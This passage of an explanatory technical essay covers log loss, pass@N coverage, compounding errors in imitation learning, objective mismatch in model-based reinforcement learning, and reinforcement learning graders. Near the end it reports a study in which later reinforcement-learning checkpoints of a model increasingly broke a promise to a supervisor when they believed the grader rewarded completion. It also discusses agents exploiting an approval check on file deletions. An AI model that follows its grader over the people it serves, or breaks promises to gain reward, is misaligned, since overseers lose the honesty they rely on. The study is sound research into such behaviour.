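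Excess log loss is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and an average doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose each question has one correct answer, and the data contain only that answer. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1/148, so its excess log loss is 5 nats per answer. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of almost 1 on 99% of the questions and e^−600 on the rest, so its excess log loss is 6 nats per answer. (A 1,000-token answer has a probability that low if the model gives each token about 0.55.) Model A has the lower log loss, but with one attempt per question it solves 0.7% of them, while B solves 99%. Model A solves 49% with 100 attempts per question and needs about 680 to reach 99%.

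A low excess log loss guarantees good coverage, because the uncovered share, Cov_N, is at most the excess divided by (ln N − 1). But the excess usually grows with the length of the response. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has an excess of 10 nats, and the bound would require about 10^44 attempts to limit the uncovered share to 10%.

Coverage is often much better than this bound suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model family contains the source's distribution, minimising log loss improves coverage faster than it reduces excess log loss, often with little or no dependence on length. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of a certain kind. A training set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of that kind, in which case the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The excess log loss is then infinite, but the model covers all but 0.1% of responses.

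They tested this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, which had to find paths through layered graphs. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the right choice followed a rule too hard for the model to learn from the data. The remaining 1% had 16 valid paths, and the training data used one of them at random. As the number of intermediate layers rose from 8 to 24, the excess log loss after training grew in proportion, but coverage got no worse.

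In a rough calculation, a model that guesses at every choice in the hard graphs gives the right path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. Going from 8 to 24 layers triples its average excess log loss from 0.14 to 0.42 nats. But the hard graphs make up 5% of the data in both cases, so the uncovered share stays at 5% for any N up to 16.

In the other experiment, coverage got worse while the excess log loss was still falling. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of graph. In a simplified version, the model has narrowed each graph to two candidate paths, one for each rule.

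| Probability given to the common rule's path | Excess log loss | Correct with 1 attempt | Correct with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% |

The second model has lower log loss, but it is the right choice for a user who gets one attempt, not for one who gets ten. In the experiment, coverage was highest partway through training, when the model had learned both rules about equally well.

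*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a language model trained further on maths problems. For large N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds (pass@N) fell as training continued, because the model became overconfident and kept repeating the same wrong answers.

A developer who knows how many attempts the system will get can train for that number. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the method for pass@N. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the objective is the logarithm of 1 − (1 − p)^N, and its gradient is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by:

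weight = N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With one attempt, the weight is always 1, which gives ordinary log loss. With ten attempts, the weight is 0.96 when p is 0.01 but nearly zero when p is 0.9, so training stops raising a probability that is already high enough. This is decision-focused learning in which the number of attempts is part of the decision task.

Developers can also keep ordinary training and choose a different checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. They can't calculate coverage directly because they don't know the source's probabilities. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@K with a large K as a substitute. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. The winner is the one that rivals least often beat by a factor of N or more in the probability they assign to validation responses.

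### How errors compound

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. If each step succeeds with probability p, this length is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. If each step has one right action, log loss is only 0.009 nats per step lower at 99.9% than at 99%, so a difference that is easy to miss in a training curve can determine whether an agent is useful.

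The formula assumes that errors are independent, their rate is constant and the agent never corrects them. Errors can accumulate faster if one leads to others. If a self-driving car is trained on a careful driver's data, the data contains no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so the car may steer badly once it drifts there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting regret can grow with the square of the task's length.

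Suppose the policy makes an error with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, it has T chances to make a first error, which can lead to errors at every later step. The expected number of errors is therefore at most T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and the car never recovers from its first error, it makes 0.055 errors on average in 10 steps and 4.9 in 100 steps, about 90 times as many. If it recovered immediately, it would average 0.01 errors in 10 steps and 0.1 in 100.

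Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The developer lets the policy act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. If an error adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected extra loss is roughly uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u is fixed. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who is available throughout training.

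Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that recorded demonstrations can be enough if the developer trains on log loss. Let M be the number of policies in the model family, n the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total payoff and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Then:

regret ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

The bound on regret doesn't depend on the length of the task. With 1,000 possible policies, a maximum payoff of 1 and a 5% chance that the bound doesn't hold, about 850 demonstrations limit regret to 0.1, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

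The proof works with whole sequences of actions. The log losses of the individual steps add up to the log loss of the sequence, so training also fits the probability of each complete demonstration. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. Regret is at most R times that chance, because R already covers any loss after the first disagreement.

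The bound in this form needs three conditions:

- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model family contains the expert's policy.
- The total payoff has a limit that doesn't depend on the task's length. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer task doesn't need a larger model family.

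If the expert's actions are partly random, regret may shrink no faster than 1/√n. If every step also earns a payoff, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training doesn't remove this worst case.

Their theorem is consistent with the 37% figure, because a policy with a fixed error rate of 1% per step still fails most 100-step tasks. But under these conditions, training on the same number of longer demonstrations lowers the error rate per step enough to offset the extra steps.

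Foster and colleagues found that, as predicted, regret didn't rise with task length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did rise in a simple language task, which was to close a string of brackets in the right order. They think this is because longer strings need a more complex policy.

For language models, the most doubtful condition is that the model family contains the expert's policy, because no model can exactly represent everyone who wrote its training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with length again when the family is misspecified. Even if the family contains a good model, the one with the lowest log loss can have an error larger by a factor proportional to T. The paper also proves that no loss that adds up errors token by token can avoid this in general.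 Another statistical method can, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

Long tasks are still hard for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra without a coding tool and Fable 5.1 with the coding tool Claude Code both scored about a fifth as high when the task had 13 steps as when it had only a few. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it used Codex, another coding tool.

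### World models that predict well and plan badly

Some agents learn how the world responds to their actions instead of copying an expert. In model-based reinforcement learning, developers train a world model to predict what follows each action, and a planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted payoff. This is predict-then-optimise over many steps. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that developers train the world model to give recorded data a high likelihood but use it to choose actions that earn a high payoff, and that a higher likelihood doesn't necessarily mean better control.

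Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or a shortcut across a frozen pond. A delivery is worth 8 by road and 10 by the shortcut. The robot arrives 95% of the time by road, but 10% of the time across the pond. Of the recorded trips, 999 in 1,000 were by road.

| World model | Forecast for the road | Forecast for the pond | Excess log loss on the records | Planner's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
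| A | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.002 | Pond | 1.0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.051 | Road | 7.6 |

Model A has a much better log loss because its only error is in a place the records hardly cover. The planner goes there because the forecast is too optimistic, as in the optimizer's curse. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes this danger and also the opposite case, in which an agent's behavior never exposes an inaccurate model's errors.

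A few pond trips would correct model A, but more records of road trips wouldn't. An agent that keeps retraining on its own experience can therefore fix such errors, as long as those errors are tolerable while it learns. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the world model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected payoff. Their algorithm performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many other solutions tried, and still describes the best way to train the world model as an open question.

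*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, because the world model only has to be accurate where the agent goes, but that it becomes critical when the environment changes. Model B values the road at 6.8, although it is worth 7.6. This error did no harm before, but if a ferry opened with a guaranteed payoff of 7, the robot would take the ferry instead of the more valuable road.

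### Actions mistaken for evidence

A model that imitates people can also go wrong by learning from its own actions as if an informed person had chosen them. Suppose diseases A and B are equally common, drug A treats disease A, and drug B treats disease B. Doctors who have seen a scan prescribe the right drug 95% of the time. The hospital's records contain the prescriptions and later test results, but not the scans. A sequence model trained on these records correctly learns that a patient who received drug A has disease A with probability 0.95.

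Now the model has to treat a patient without a scan, so it picks a drug at random and happens to prescribe drug A. From the prescription in the record, it infers a 95% chance of disease A, although the true chance is still 50%. A test that is right 80% of the time then points to disease B. The model lowers its probability of disease A from 95% to 83% and continues with drug A. Had it started from 50%, it would have reached 20% and switched drugs.

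*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions. They occur when a hidden factor, here the scan, influenced the actions in the training data. The model has learned observational probabilities but needs interventional ones, in which its own choice of drug is not evidence about the disease. It should update its belief about the disease only on what happens after the choice.

One way to teach this is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been. This resembles DAgger but corrects a different error. The problem doesn't arise if the records include everything the experts used, and *Shaking the foundations* acknowledges that self-delusion may not matter much in many practical domains.

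Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in language models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then repeatedly named a word and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models they compared, made an error within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the history of each model's answers to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at step 100.

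Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on prediction, since the likeliest continuation of an error-filled text contains more errors. If so, the model is treating its past answers as evidence about how careful their author is. They didn't test for a hidden factor, so the experiment supports the theory of self-delusion only indirectly. Larger models showed the effect too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

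### Reinforcement learning as training on payoff

After training a language model on text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The objective is now the payoff, as measured by the grader. Because the model makes these attempts itself, training also includes the situations that its errors lead to.

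*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on simple decision problems, including tic-tac-toe and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. The models tended to settle on an option too early and to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their context. They also failed to act on what they knew (a "knowing-doing gap"), much as the models in RiskEval kept answering when the penalty made abstaining better. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap, but these were small, clearly scored problems, where the grader could hardly be wrong about the payoff.

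Reinforcement learning still depends on what the model learned from prediction, because a grader can reward only behaviour that occurs. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the developer samples eight attempts at a time, fewer than 1% of those groups will contain a success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested an extreme case by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. A model that already produced it 42.8% of the time learned quickly, while one that never produced it in 10,000 samples didn't learn it at all. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than the original models on reasoning problems when both get only a few attempts, but that the original models often catch up when both get many.

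The best model to start from may therefore not be the one with the lowest log loss or the highest success rate. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, found this with simulated robots that learned from demonstrations. They measured how often at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeded. For large k, this rate peaked early in training and then fell, while the success rate of single attempts kept rising or levelled off. Suppose an early policy succeeds 60% of the time from one position and 20% from another, and a later policy succeeds 90% and 0% of the time. The later policy has the higher average, 45% against 40%. But with ten attempts from each position, the early policy succeeds at least once 95% of the time on average, and the later one 50%.

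Sun and colleagues then compared an earlier checkpoint with the final one, choosing pairs with similar single-attempt success. They had each checkpoint make the same number of attempts, then trained a new policy on the demonstrations plus that checkpoint's successes. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded 37.1% of the time when the added successes came from the earlier checkpoint and 32.1% when they came from the final one. On a task that involved putting away a mug, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%. The earlier checkpoint was also the better starting point for reinforcement learning. But among much earlier checkpoints with clearly lower single-attempt success, the better choice depended on the task and on how much further training the developer could do.

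The more serious risk is that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn to follow the grader instead of the people they are supposed to serve. They took several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

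| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise during the run, while sensitivity to differences between other parties changed little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises. That could explain a shift in both columns, but not why the difference between them grew. The checkpoints were not finished products, so the percentages don't measure how often models in public use would behave this way.

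More training of the same kind may not remove the problem. If a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers' intentions take the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either model. Developers can add cases where the grader's scores conflict with their intentions, but only if they can recognise those cases and score them correctly. A model that predicts the corrected scores will then do well on those cases too.

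### A separate predictor or one trained agent

A developer can train a model on log loss to forecast the results of the available actions, then have ordinary code pick the action with the highest expected payoff. If the payoffs change, the developer edits a number instead of retraining the model. If the system does badly, the developer can check its record to see whether the forecasts or the payoffs were wrong. Training also doesn't reward the model for matching a grader's opinion, because its score depends on what happened. But as Oesterheld and colleagues showed, this holds only if the model can't gain by influencing the outcome, or if its training treats outcomes as fixed.

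The tests by Terven and colleagues partly support this design. An external rule beat the model's own decisions, but it needed calibration data from the same kind of questions. Each action an agent takes changes the mix of cases it meets, so the predictor has to be accurate in the situations that the decision rule leads to.

Long tasks also make it harder to plan from forecasts. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion plans. A planner can search only a small part of them, and it needs an interventional forecast from the predictor for each plan it considers. An agent trained end to end learns which actions to take without forecasting every alternative, and its training can focus a limited model's accuracy on the choices that matter most. It is therefore the more practical design for writing software or controlling a robot.

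End-to-end training doesn't always produce better decisions, as Donti and colleagues found with their policy networks. It also hides the payoff. If an explicit rule contains the wrong payoff, people can read it and correct it, but they have to infer a trained agent's goals from its behaviour, which is why Højmark and colleagues needed such an elaborate test.

The two designs can work together when a few actions can cause large losses that people can state in advance. Suppose an agent that manages files can save 1 by deleting a file, but the loss is 100 if someone still needs it. The agent can do the rest of its work as trained, while a separate program blocks any deletion unless the predicted chance that someone needs the file is below 0.01. The developer should calibrate this predictor on the files that the agent proposes to delete, which may differ from files in general. The developer also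 shouldn't reward the agent for getting deletions approved, because the predictor would then become another grader for the agent to exploit.
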